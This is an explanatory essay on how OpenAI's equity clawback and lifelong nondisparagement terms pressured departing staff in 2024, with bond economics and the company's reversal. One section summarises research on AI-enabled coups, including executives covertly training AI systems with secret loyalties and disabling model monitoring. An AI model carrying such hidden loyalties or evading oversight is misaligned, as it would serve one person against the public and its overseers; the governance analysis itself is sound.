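# Equity clawbacks and nondisparagement agreements as loyalty instruments at AI developers

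## How pay that can be withdrawn secures loyalty

In an equity clawback, a company takes back ownership, or a claim on its profits, that an employee has already earned. A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true statements. Either can exist without the other, but they became a single subject in AI governance in May 2024, when reporters revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong nondisparagement agreement. OpenAI apologised and withdrew the terms within weeks. The episode raised the old question of how far leaders can secure silence or obedience from the people around them by keeping hold of something those people would hate to lose.

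### What staff at a private AI company own

Employees at private AI companies receive a cash salary and a grant of equity, and for many the equity is worth far more. The equity vests, meaning the employee earns it in instalments over an agreed period of work, commonly four years. Someone who leaves halfway keeps the vested half and loses the rest. Most people would assume that vested equity belongs to the employee as firmly as last month's salary does.

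Equity can take the form of stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once the holder has met certain conditions. Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI granted profit participation units (PPUs), which were shares in future profits held through a separate company. Sherwood News explained that outside investors held a similar claim, having put money into OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary in return for a share of its profits, and so did not own OpenAI in the usual sense. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for the company's staff, covers both PPUs and newer stock units. It notes that PPU holders, unlike option holders, have nothing to exercise before realising the value.

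All of this is wealth on paper. Owners of listed shares can sell them on any trading day, but owners of equity in a private company generally need its permission to sell, and find buyers mainly when it arranges a tender offer, an organised sale to the company or to investors it has approved. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, reported an early OpenAI tender that let investors buy employees' profit units. In December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), OpenAI arranged for the Japanese investor SoftBank to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share from roughly 400 current and former staff, an average of $4 million each if SoftBank bought the full amount. Only people whose units dated back more than two years could take part. The company can also limit how much each person sells. Negi, in *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*, puts the cap at $30 million a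 person in the October 2025 sale. Even after a stock market listing, a lock-up period may bar holders from selling for some time.

A company that decides when sales happen and who may join them therefore has leverage over former staff without cancelling their equity. Someone it shuts out of every tender still owns the units but cannot turn them into cash. OpenAI's valuation doubled in the year before the SoftBank sale, and the paper wealth of anyone who could not sell grew with it, until for some people it far exceeded everything else they owned.

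### The papers at the door

Companies commonly ask departing staff to sign an agreement, which usually centers on a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer, such as a claim for unfair dismissal or unpaid wages. The company may also add a nondisparagement clause, a nondisclosure clause, or both. A nondisclosure clause is a promise to keep stated information secret, which can include the existence of the agreement itself. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because of the agreement or because they have no criticism to make.

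A contract is normally binding only if each side gives something in return for the other's promise, which lawyers call consideration. In an exit agreement, the consideration is usually severance pay, money beyond what the company already owes. An employee who turns down severance is no worse off, but one who refuses to sign under threat of a clawback loses money they had already earned. Paying a hundred departing employees $50,000 each for their silence would cost the company $5 million, while threatening to claw back their vested equity costs nothing as long as they believe the threat.

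### Earned pay as a bond

Economists use the word bond for something valuable that a person hands over and gets back only on good behaviour. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government could stop its enforcers from taking bribes when it catches only some of those who do. If the job pays well above what an official could earn elsewhere, dismissal means a large loss of income, and with a large enough gap honesty is the better choice even when detection is unlikely. The government can recover the cost of the high wage by charging recruits an entrance fee. The fee and wage together work as a bond, which the official pays on the first day and gets back over an honest career. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, applied related reasoning to the pensions of American state and local police.

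Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, reduced the arithmetic to its barest form. A worker hands the firm a bond of value V and then either works or shirks. Shirking is worth 1 to the worker. The firm notices with probability p, keeps the bond and withholds the wage, and the worker walks into another job at the going rate. If the firm pays no more than that rate, the worker stays honest as long as

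p × V ≥ 1.

A firm that catches one shirker in a hundred needs a bond a hundred times the gain from shirking. Even a bond that large costs the firm nothing, because every honest worker gets it back. The cheapest policy is therefore to spend nothing on monitoring and require an enormous bond.

Real firms monitor their workers instead of relying on large penalties. Dickens and his co-authors found that about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming held jobs as supervisors or inspectors, and they cited a survey that put business spending on security at about $12 billion a year. They thought the most likely reasons were that the law restricts penalty clauses and that harsh punishments damage morale. They also considered another explanation, that whoever holds a bond has a motive to abuse it. They doubted this mattered for the typical employer, but it bears closely on exit agreements.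 A firm can falsely accuse an honest worker and keep the money. Sending forfeited bonds to charity does not solve the problem, because the employer can still threaten forfeiture to extract something else, such as longer hours or a lower wage. An employer can also use a bond posted against shirking to enforce a demand for silence.

Few employers ask recruits to post a cash bond, but deferred pay can serve the same purpose. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, compared the unpaid part of a worker's wages to a trust fund that the worker loses if caught shirking. The fund is nearly empty at the start of a career and deters nobody, so in their model the firm does best to watch new workers closely and relax as the fund grows. Unvested equity works the same way, except that a rise in the company's valuation can double the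 fund without the company setting aside more money. Vesting should return the bond to the worker, but a clawback term lets the company keep using equity the worker has already earned as a bond.

Akerlof and Katz assumed that firms keep their word because a reputation for honesty is profitable. As evidence, they noted that 75% of pension beneficiaries in one sample received at least one post-retirement increase between 1973 and 1979, though many of the firms had no legal duty to give any. Reputation can restrain an employer that holds a bond, but only if future recruits hear how the firm treated earlier employees, and a nondisclosure clause that covers the agreement's own existence removes that restraint.

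### Staying, obeying, keeping silent

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to starts to go wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty, by which he meant attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives voice time to work.

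Employers can use pay to secure retention, obedience and silence in different ways. Unvested equity gives employees a reason to stay because they forfeit it if they resign. It also gives them a reason to obey, since refusing an instruction can lead to dismissal and the loss of that equity. It has no power over people who have already resigned. They know the organisation from the inside and have no job left to lose, so leaving ordinarily makes it less risky to speak out. An employer that wants former staff to stay silent has to keep control of something they still have after leaving, and vested equity is the obvious candidate.

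Staying, obeying and keeping quiet do not always go together. An engineer may stay for the money but leak to a journalist, or carry out every instruction and resign the day the last instalment vests. Another may leave in protest and say nothing for years. Evidence that equity retains employees is therefore weak evidence that it keeps them obedient or quiet.

### The price of speaking

The bond condition carries over to speech with little change. A person stays silent if

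p × V > b,

where V is the value at risk, p is the chance that the company carries out its threat, and b is what speaking is worth to that person in money terms, conscience included. The meaning of p has shifted, though. For bribes and shirking it is mostly the chance of getting caught. A former employee who criticises a company in public under their own name is certain to be noticed, and the doubt is over whether the company would really cancel the equity, with the bad press and the lawsuit that might follow. For an anonymous tip both doubts apply, and p is smaller. What counts in either case is the employee's own estimate of p, which may be well off the mark.

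Suppose a departing employee has $350,000 in savings and vested units worth $2 million, so the units make up 85% of their wealth. They estimate a 5% chance that the company would cancel the units if they spoke out. Their expected loss from speaking out is then about $100,000, or 4.25% of their wealth. For someone indifferent to risk, that would be the full financial cost.

Hardly anyone is indifferent to a risk of losing 85% of what they own. Economists often describe caution of this kind with logarithmic utility, under which every halving of wealth hurts equally, whether it takes a person from $2 million to $1 million or from $100,000 to $50,000. The certain loss L (as a share of wealth) that would be exactly as bad as the gamble solves

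ln(1 − L) = 0.95 × ln(1) + 0.05 × ln(0.15).

The first term on the right is zero and the second is about −0.095, so L is about 9%. For this employee, a one-in-twenty threat is therefore as bad as a certain loss of roughly $210,000, more than twice the expected loss.

Most of that premium comes from holding nearly all of one's wealth in the units, so the company's control over sales matters. If the same person had sold half the units in a tender offer, they would have $1.35 million in cash, before tax, and $1 million still at risk. The equivalent certain loss would fall to about 2.7% of wealth, or $64,000. A company therefore has a stronger hold on people when it doesn't let them sell.

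The formula is crude because it assumes logarithmic utility and ignores that some people will not trade conscience for money at any price. It still shows how a threat can work without being carried out. The employee in the example stays quiet and keeps the units, so the company spends nothing and records no cancellations. A company whose threat frightened nobody, and which never meant to act on it, would have the same records. A company can therefore truthfully say it has never taken back anyone's vested equity even if the clause silenced many people.

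### Why insiders matter at an AI developer

Employees' silence about a bad manager or an oversold product does some harm at any firm. The case for worrying more about AI developers rests on an argument that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) made in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research group Forethought. They observe that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to process them, and that at every stage someone can refuse or talk. Their examples include soldiers who would not take part in coups, corporate whistleblowers, and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior American officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him.

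The same dependence constrains the head of an AI company. Davidson and his co-authors worry that an executive might have AI systems built with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve the executive's interests while appearing to serve everyone else's. Such systems could help the executive seize power once they were installed in a government or an army. In April 2025 they judged that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult because it would take a large amount of technical work. They want companies to keep it difficult by splitting development among teams, having several people review the code, telling a significant number of employees what the systems can do, and protecting whistleblowers.

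Those safeguards are worth little if the employee who notices something keeps quiet about it. In the silence inequality, b must be huge for anyone who knows of a plot to seize power, so a loss equivalent to 9% of wealth would not stop many people from exposing one. But an employee is unlikely to come across a finished plot. An engineer is more likely to see an odd change to the training code, or learn that one executive now uses a model with its monitoring switched off, and there may be an innocent explanation. Reporting an ambiguous sign is worth much less to the engineer, so a modest threat to their equity could be enough to keep them quiet.

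If staff are a check on leaders because leaders need them, that check weakens as AI does more of the work. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI systems to eventually replace human researchers, leaving a few executives directing an automated workforce. Anthropic says its Claude models already write much of the company's code.

Wrongdoing is much easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one speaks is 98% if 200 people know and 18% if ten do. Reducing that number helps a leader with something to hide more than any contract clause could, and it leaves fewer people for a clause to silence. Automation might also supply new witnesses, and Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks them for help with a coup. Whether the systems would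 do so depends on how the company trains them, and the executives they would have to report control that training.

### Coup-proofing

Rulers have long had to manage insiders who could overthrow them, and political scientists call one part of this coup-proofing. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, defined it as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup" and found five elements common to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to him by family, ethnicity or religion. He builds a second armed force alongside the regular army, and several security agencies that watch the army and one another. He also encourages professional expertise among regular officers and funds all of these measures. Syria shows how much such methods can change. It had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, and Hafez al-Asad, who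 took power in the last of them, was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote. Most of the five elements work by dividing and watching the armed forces, and loyalty payments (money, property, posts or privileges that keep someone from leaving, disobeying or speaking out) are only part of coup-proofing. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an analysis of coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing extends rulers' time in office but the general risk of a coup stays high.

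## OpenAI's exit documents, 2019 to May 2024

OpenAI's exit terms became public in May 2024, in the same week that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its long-term safety team with him, resigned. Leike at first announced only "I resigned", and outsiders wondered why people leaving the company said so little. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, gave a reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, which banned them for life from criticizing the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity. Five days later, Vox published key papers from a leak of several hundred pages.

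### The sixty-day clause

OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements predate its threats to equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reports that the company had asked departing employees to sign them since at least 2017. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit and had no equity to grant, and a former employee from that year confirmed in a comment that his exit agreement did not threaten any loss of equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, the year the company created its for-profit arm.

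Employees received their profit participation units under a grant agreement and held them through a separate holding company called Aestas. Section 4 of the agreement required anyone who left with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. Vox found the same condition in the holding company's documents, which include OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023). When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a separation letter that cited section 4 and repeated the deadline.

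A recruit who read section 4 closely would have expected to sign an ordinary waiver of legal claims on leaving, and would have had little reason to object. The "General Release" that departing employees received also contained a lifelong nondisparagement clause and a ban on disclosing its terms. By then they had years of vested units at stake and could no longer bargain over the grant.

### What the release contained

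The nondisparagement clause covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" that the employee made to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Companies can already sue for defamation, but only over false statements. The clause also covered true ones, because a statement can be disparaging or derogatory without being false.

In the confidentiality clause, the employee promised "now and forever" to keep the agreement's terms secret. A separate clause made anyone who broke these promises liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". A signer who broke them could therefore lose the units and also owe damages, which had no stated limit and might in principle have exceeded everything the person owned.

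People disagreed about how much the release prohibited. The LessWrong post first described it as banning any action that might damage OpenAI's finances, because signers promised not to interfere with the company's relationships with investors, suppliers and staff. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed one of the agreements, replied that this promise only stopped people from stealing business relationships. The post now notes his objection. Hilton's reading is more natural for this type of clause, but a former employee without a lawyer had no easy way of knowing that, and the confidentiality clause discouraged them from asking around.

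Vox found that the only consideration OpenAI's release gave employees in return for signing was that they could keep the units they had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called a threat to take vested equity "egregious and unusual". Her comment does not establish whether a court would have upheld such an agreement.

The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed, looks more like a normal exchange. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a June 2024 roundup of commentary, summarises his account that he lost his job just before his first equity was due to vest, and that he refused OpenAI's offer of that equity, worth close to a million dollars, in return for signing the exit papers. Since the equity had not vested, OpenAI was offering him something he did not already own. But an employer can also dismiss someone just before their equity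 vests so that it can offer the equity in return for a signature. The roundup raises the suspicion that OpenAI did this, without evidence that it was the company's motive.

The confidentiality clause kept current employees from learning the terms they would face when they left. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) quotes an employee who resigned in June 2024 and wrote in a company-wide discussion channel that the news had left them "shocked and angered". This person had worked under the sixty-day clause and learned what it meant from the press. The confidentiality clause thus also protected OpenAI from reputational damage that might have restrained it. That damage came quickly once the terms were public. The June roundup quotes Ravi Parikh, who argued that a million dollars of OpenAI equity was worth far less than the same sum at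 Anthropic or the French developer Mistral, partly because OpenAI controlled who could sell.

### Seven days to decide

The grant papers gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and was told by email that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". A second asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". The sender added that this was true for everyone and that "we're just doing things by the book".

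A week gave departing employees little time to find an employment lawyer, have them check a long contract against the holding company's papers, and decide what to do about a sum that might exceed all their other savings. The deadline also made them more likely to rely on the company's own description of the risk, and the emails could only raise their estimate of the chance that the company would carry out its threat. Someone who got legal advice might have concluded that the threat was weak. Most of the people Vox learned about signed.

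One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. Instead of defending the cancellation clause to him, OpenAI sent new papers with a different threat: if he did not sign, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would keep his units but be unable to sell them.

For someone who needed the money soon, being excluded from company-approved sales was nearly the same as having their units cancelled. Those sales were the only practical way to turn units into cash, because OpenAI had no stock market listing in prospect in 2024 and its valuation of more than $80 billion made a takeover unlikely. Waiting for profits was a poor alternative, since according to the first page of the Aestas agreement, the company "may never make a profit" and has no duty to try. Exclusion was a milder threat to someone who could wait, because a listing might one day open another way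 to sell. It was also easier to reconcile with OpenAI's public position that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

The exit papers also limited tender offers to people who complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", according to CNBC. Former employees who had signed therefore still depended on the company's judgement of their conduct at each later sale. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat to exclude the man who objected.

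### The holding company's powers

The sixty-day clause was one of several powers OpenAI had over a former employee's units. Vox and CNBC between them reported four. Altman signed the papers of 10 April 2023 as chief executive.

| Whom it affected | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Leavers who did not sign a general release within 60 days | Cancel their vested units |
| Employees whom the company dismissed | Reduce their vested units to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion" |
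| Anyone who had left | Buy back their units at "Fair Market Value", or make them sell, at any time |
| Everyone who held units | Decide whether they could take part in a tender offer |

The power over dismissed employees mattered most to people still at the company, because they could lose years of past pay if OpenAI later fired them. Hilton described a related term in the papers that staff signed on joining, under which they could lose vested equity if OpenAI dismissed them for "cause", which included breach of confidentiality. An engineer who gave an internal safety document to a journalist therefore risked losing both the job and all the equity earned in it. OpenAI had withdrawn that term by June 2024.

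Former employees worried that OpenAI could force them to redeem their units at an unfair price. They told CNBC that each time they received units, they had to send the IRS a statement that the grant had a fair market value of $0. They asked OpenAI whether it could therefore take their units for nothing, and the company answered that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

The form is weaker evidence for that fear than it looks. For US tax purposes, a share in future profits is commonly valued at zero on the day of the grant, because the holder would receive nothing if the company closed that day. That value is not an estimate of the units' worth three years later, and investors had since paid large sums for identical units. A company that redeemed them at zero would have had to explain those sales. However, OpenAI's answer described only its past conduct, not what it might do in the future.

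Forcing someone to sell their equity could have punished them even if OpenAI paid a fair price. The company was valued at about $80 billion when Vox published the papers and, as Fortune reported, at $157 billion in the fundraising that October. Someone forced to sell at the market price in May would have missed a near doubling in value within five months. Former employees told Vox that the number of powers OpenAI held worried them, because it could give up any one of them and keep the others.

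### Who could sell, and how much

OpenAI had already used its discretion over share sales to give former employees worse terms than current ones. By June 2024 it had held three tender rounds: one in mid-2021, one between April and June 2023, and one between November 2023 and March 2024. According to an internal document obtained by CNBC, former employees typically sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

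At those limits, a current employee with $10 million of vested units could sell everything in one round. A former employee with the same amount would have needed five rounds, and the company planned about one a year. During those years most of their wealth would have stayed in units that OpenAI could redeem or refuse to let them sell. The lower limit thus gave staff a reason to stay until the next sale, and it left former staff exposed to these powers for longer. Current employees could also give units to charity in the company's "donation rounds", which had tax advantages, but former employees could not expect to take part. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now runs METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that the company had not let her donate her units or give them to a colleague. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of her OpenAI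 equity, and then had to wait for an opportunity to sell.

Former employees who had joined competitors did not take part in the tender offers and instead sold directly to OpenAI or to a buyer it had approved. OpenAI said the law required it to give every buyer and seller in a tender the same information, and that earlier rounds had involved detailed financial data and unannounced dealings with Microsoft. This is a reasonable ground for keeping a rival's employees out of the same sale, but it does not explain a lower limit for someone who left to teach or retire. OpenAI said it treated former staff in general separately to avoid delaying sales by current staff, and to learn how much current staff wished to sell before committing to terms for people who had left. That explains the order of the sales better than it explains a limit one-fifth as high.

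OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had received offers at the same price, whatever they had signed. This could be true despite the unequal limits, since it concerns the price per unit, not the number of units. Lawyers disagreed about how unusual the arrangement was. One, who asked not to be named, called the treatment of people at competitors "undue pressure". Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray thought OpenAI was playing hardball but was far from alone, because private companies generally have wide discretion over resales of their shares. The limits were ordinary enough on their own, but they became more threatening alongside exit papers that made the right to sell depend on a promise of silence.

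### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. In a statement that the June roundup reproduces, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed. He and his wife discussed it and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told the company he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and it accepted his decision.

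In May, simeon_c suggested in the LessWrong thread *simeon_c's Shortform* that charitable funders repay part of whatever Kokotajlo had given up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". Another commenter assumed he meant unvested equity.

Kokotajlo later told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the article. That is consistent with the equity being 85% of his family's wealth, which would put the total at $2 million and leave them $300,000 without it. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity itself at approximately $2 million. His own lower figure is the better one to use, though any figure depends on a unit price that only OpenAI's sales could establish.

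Under logarithmic utility, losing 85% of one's wealth is as bad as having it halved about 2.7 times. Kokotajlo believed that the loss was close to certain, rather than a one-in-twenty risk. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, was not yet sure what he would want to say, and did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. His refusal preserved his right to state an opinion, but it did not free him to reveal what he had learned at work, because he still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined.

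His case does not show whether OpenAI would have carried out the threat, because the company withdrew it before his deadline. He left in April, so the sixty days would have ended between 31 May and 29 June. On 17 May, after Piper's article appeared, OpenAI stated that it would not cancel vested equity over a refusal to sign, and within days it dropped the demand from its standard papers.

### How many people signed

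Kokotajlo was the only person known to have refused the agreement with vested units at stake and to have spoken about it under his own name. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compiled a list of former staff, partly from the database AI Watch, and concluded that over 500 people may have signed the agreement. At that point, five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them, and seven had reported that the terms did not apply to them.

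The figure counts people who left, and the post inferred that they had signed from the pressure to do so. The count therefore includes some people who never signed anything. One former employee commented that he had left before any equity vested. Others had left before 2019 and had no units to lose, though they may still have signed a nondisparagement clause. The post originally singled out at least nine people who worked in safety evaluation or AI policy, and three of them then reported that they had not signed. That group is too small and prominent to extrapolate from, but it suggests that the true number of signatories on the list was well below 500. The post also acknowledged that its list was incomplete, so it missed some people who had signed.

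The confidentiality clause makes it difficult to get a better count. Former employees who had signed could not admit it, and those who had not signed had little reason to say so. Some internet companies state on their websites that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and delete the statement if one arrives. The writers borrowed this idea and asked former OpenAI staff who were free to speak to come forward, so that readers could infer that those who stayed silent may have signed.

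Whether someone signed is also an imperfect guide to whether they held back criticism. Barnes, who had signed, recalled that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, and she assumed the agreement allowed reasonable, factual criticism. In 2023 she sold all her units, which left the company nothing to cancel. She thought signing had probably influenced her in another way, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept agreements. She thought ordinary confidentiality promises and the companies' informal power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues mattered more.

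Hilton similarly argued that enforcing the clause would have looked so bad for OpenAI that its main effect depended on how constrained each signer felt, and that some signers may not even have noticed it. He still called the company's use of the agreements highly inappropriate. Other commenters replied that outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator's mild remarks about OpenAI reflect a real opinion or a hidden contract, so undisclosed agreements damage trust even in signers who ignored them. Hilton and Barnes are also a skewed sample, because the people most frightened by the agreement were the least likely to discuss it publicly.

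### What the leaders knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked the spokesperson whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May, Altman acknowledged in a post that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He called it one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said that a team had been fixing the papers for about a month. Kwon gave staff the same timing and said that the failure to notice the provision sooner "is on me".

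Senior executives had signed the documents that Vox published four days later. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the separation letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. All three signatures on the signature page of the holding company's papers were Altman's.

Gizmodo took the leak as a sign that Altman knew, but his signatures are weaker evidence than that. Chief executives often sign long legal documents drafted by their lawyers without reading every clause, and Altman could have approved the company's power to cancel units without learning how staff were using it against people who resigned. His signature does show that he was formally responsible for that power. The narrowest version of his defence is that he had no idea the company's papers contained such terms, which can be true only if he signed them unread.

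Kwon's position is harder to defend. The holding company's documents are long, but the separation letter says in one plain sentence that departing employees with vested units must sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Anyone who signed that letter could have read the threat in it. Kwon said his team caught the problem about a month before the story broke, which would be around the time Kokotajlo resigned. Vox dated the email refusing a departing employee more time only to "this spring", so OpenAI may have sent it before or after the discovery.

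The strongest evidence that someone in authority understood the arrangement is the second set of papers. After a former employee's legal challenge, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and threatened to bar him from selling it instead. OpenAI could hardly have made that change without someone knowing the purpose of the first threat, though that person may not have been Altman or Kwon. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the holding company's papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon responded that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us" and was trying to fix the problem as quickly as possible.

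## OpenAI's reversal in May and June 2024

OpenAI withdrew its exit terms in stages. It made the first concession in May 2024, just after Piper's story appeared, and was still sending notices to former staff in July. Most concessions followed a report about a power that the company's previous statement had left in place.

### Six days in May

OpenAI did not reply to Piper before she published on Friday 17 May. In a statement sent afterwards, it promised not to cancel the vested equity of people who refused to sign a release or a nondisparagement agreement. This helped Kokotajlo but did little for the larger group who had signed, because their nondisparagement agreements still bound them and OpenAI had not said what would happen to someone who broke one.

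Altman's post the next day was broader. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and told former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him so that the company could fix it. The offer was awkward for them because, to be released from a promise not to criticise OpenAI, they first had to tell its chief executive that the promise bothered them.

OpenAI went further once Vox had the leaked papers. On 22 May, the day Vox published them, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Each of the three had signed some of the papers. OpenAI told Vox that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was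 mutual". It also promised to contact those people itself, so they no longer had to approach Altman individually.

OpenAI sent the memo to former staff on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted its main assurance that, whether or not the recipient had signed, "OpenAI has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". The company also gave up any nonsolicitation terms, which are promises not to poach former colleagues or clients. A few recipients publicly confirmed receiving the memo.

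If Altman and Kwon were right that OpenAI was already making a correction before the story broke, the company might have dropped the sixty-day clause even without the publicity.

### The argument over share sales

In May OpenAI did not promise to stop threatening to bar people from selling their equity, a threat it had used against the employee who hired a lawyer. It told Vox only that it did not expect former employees' eligibility to sell to change. Vox's story on the leaked papers called on the company to commit to not excluding anyone from sales for refusing to sign or for criticising it. In late May a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude people from tender offers under any circumstances, and whether it would ever force them to sell at fair market value. He was still waiting for an answer when he spoke to CNBC in June. OpenAI told CNBC that it was responding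 to individual inquiries.

The employee who had written in a company channel of being "shocked and angered" wrote, after hearing the leaders' explanations, that "my trust in them has been completely broken". In the same message, the employee addressed Altman by name and asked how he expected people to trust him to develop artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most tasks) when he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing employees.

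OpenAI tried to ease the worry with an internal document called "Overview and Recap of OpenAI's Tender Process". The document explained why the company ran separate share sales for current staff, former staff and people who had joined competitors, and kept that separation in place. CNBC reported its contents on 11 June, along with the $2 million and $10 million limits. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell shares in private companies, told CNBC that treating former employees as the other team would damage morale, since "employees are going to become ex-employees".

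Less than two weeks later, OpenAI had abandoned most of the arrangement. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, published on 24 June, described a new policy that OpenAI had sent out the previous week through its equity management software. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit. Former staff working for competitors would join the same tender offers as other former staff. OpenAI would also stop enforcing the clause that let it force holders to redeem their units.

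This sequence is better evidence than the May one that publicity drove the changes. After its apology, OpenAI could have reconsidered its sale rules but chose to explain them. It dropped them only after the press reported the limits. There were other influences. Staff were arguing about the subject internally, and on 10 June OpenAI announced a new finance chief, Sarah Friar, who may have had her own view of the rules. Still, OpenAI already knew its own limits in late May, so it did not need to discover anything new about the sales before dropping the rules in late June.

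### What OpenAI gave up, and in what form

OpenAI addressed each of its powers in different words, mostly by promising how it would act in future rather than by changing a contract.

| Power | What OpenAI undertook | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | It "will not cancel, any vested units" | Memo of 23 May; the company later reported updating its documents |
| Barring people from sales | Current and former staff "will have the same sales limit" | Policy document, June |
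| Forcing holders to redeem | It "will not enforce any provision" that forces redemption at fair market value | Policy document, June, with a promise to revise the contracts |
| Enforcing nondisparagement clauses | Release from existing clauses, except mutual ones | Statement of 22 May and memo of 23 May |

OpenAI's firmest commitment was not to cancel vested equity. Each former employee received it in writing, and it covered people who had never signed anything. On 1 August, Altman went further, writing in a post quoted by The Washington Post (2024) that OpenAI had in May "voided" the provisions that gave it the right to cancel vested equity. If that was literally true, OpenAI had given up the right itself, not just promised not to use it.

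OpenAI's concession on sales gave every participant the same selling limit but did not guarantee that any particular person could participate. The exit papers had made participation depend on compliance with company policies "as determined by OpenAI", and CNBC reported no change to that condition. The new policy also openly kept a preference for current staff. If holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, former staff might have to accept a cutback.

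OpenAI promised not to use the forced redemption clause and to rewrite it later. Until OpenAI amended the text, a new chief executive or a buyer of the company would have inherited the power to force redemption, along with a policy document that said the power would not be used.

The exception for mutual agreements covered people to whom the company had also promised something, normally not to disparage them. OpenAI could have released these employees while remaining bound itself, but it kept both promises in force. Some of the employees may have valued the company's promise and preferred to keep the agreement intact. They had probably negotiated for that promise, with a lawyer or from a senior position, so the exception may have applied mostly to people who knew a good deal about the company. Bloomberg described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees, without giving a number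 for the rest.

OpenAI did not state this exception consistently. Kwon included it in a letter to senators on 31 July, as Bloomberg's report on NDTV noted. Within two days, however, a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The Washington Post that the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees back in May". A former employee with a mutual agreement who read only the second statement might have wrongly concluded that they were free to speak.

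### The right to warn

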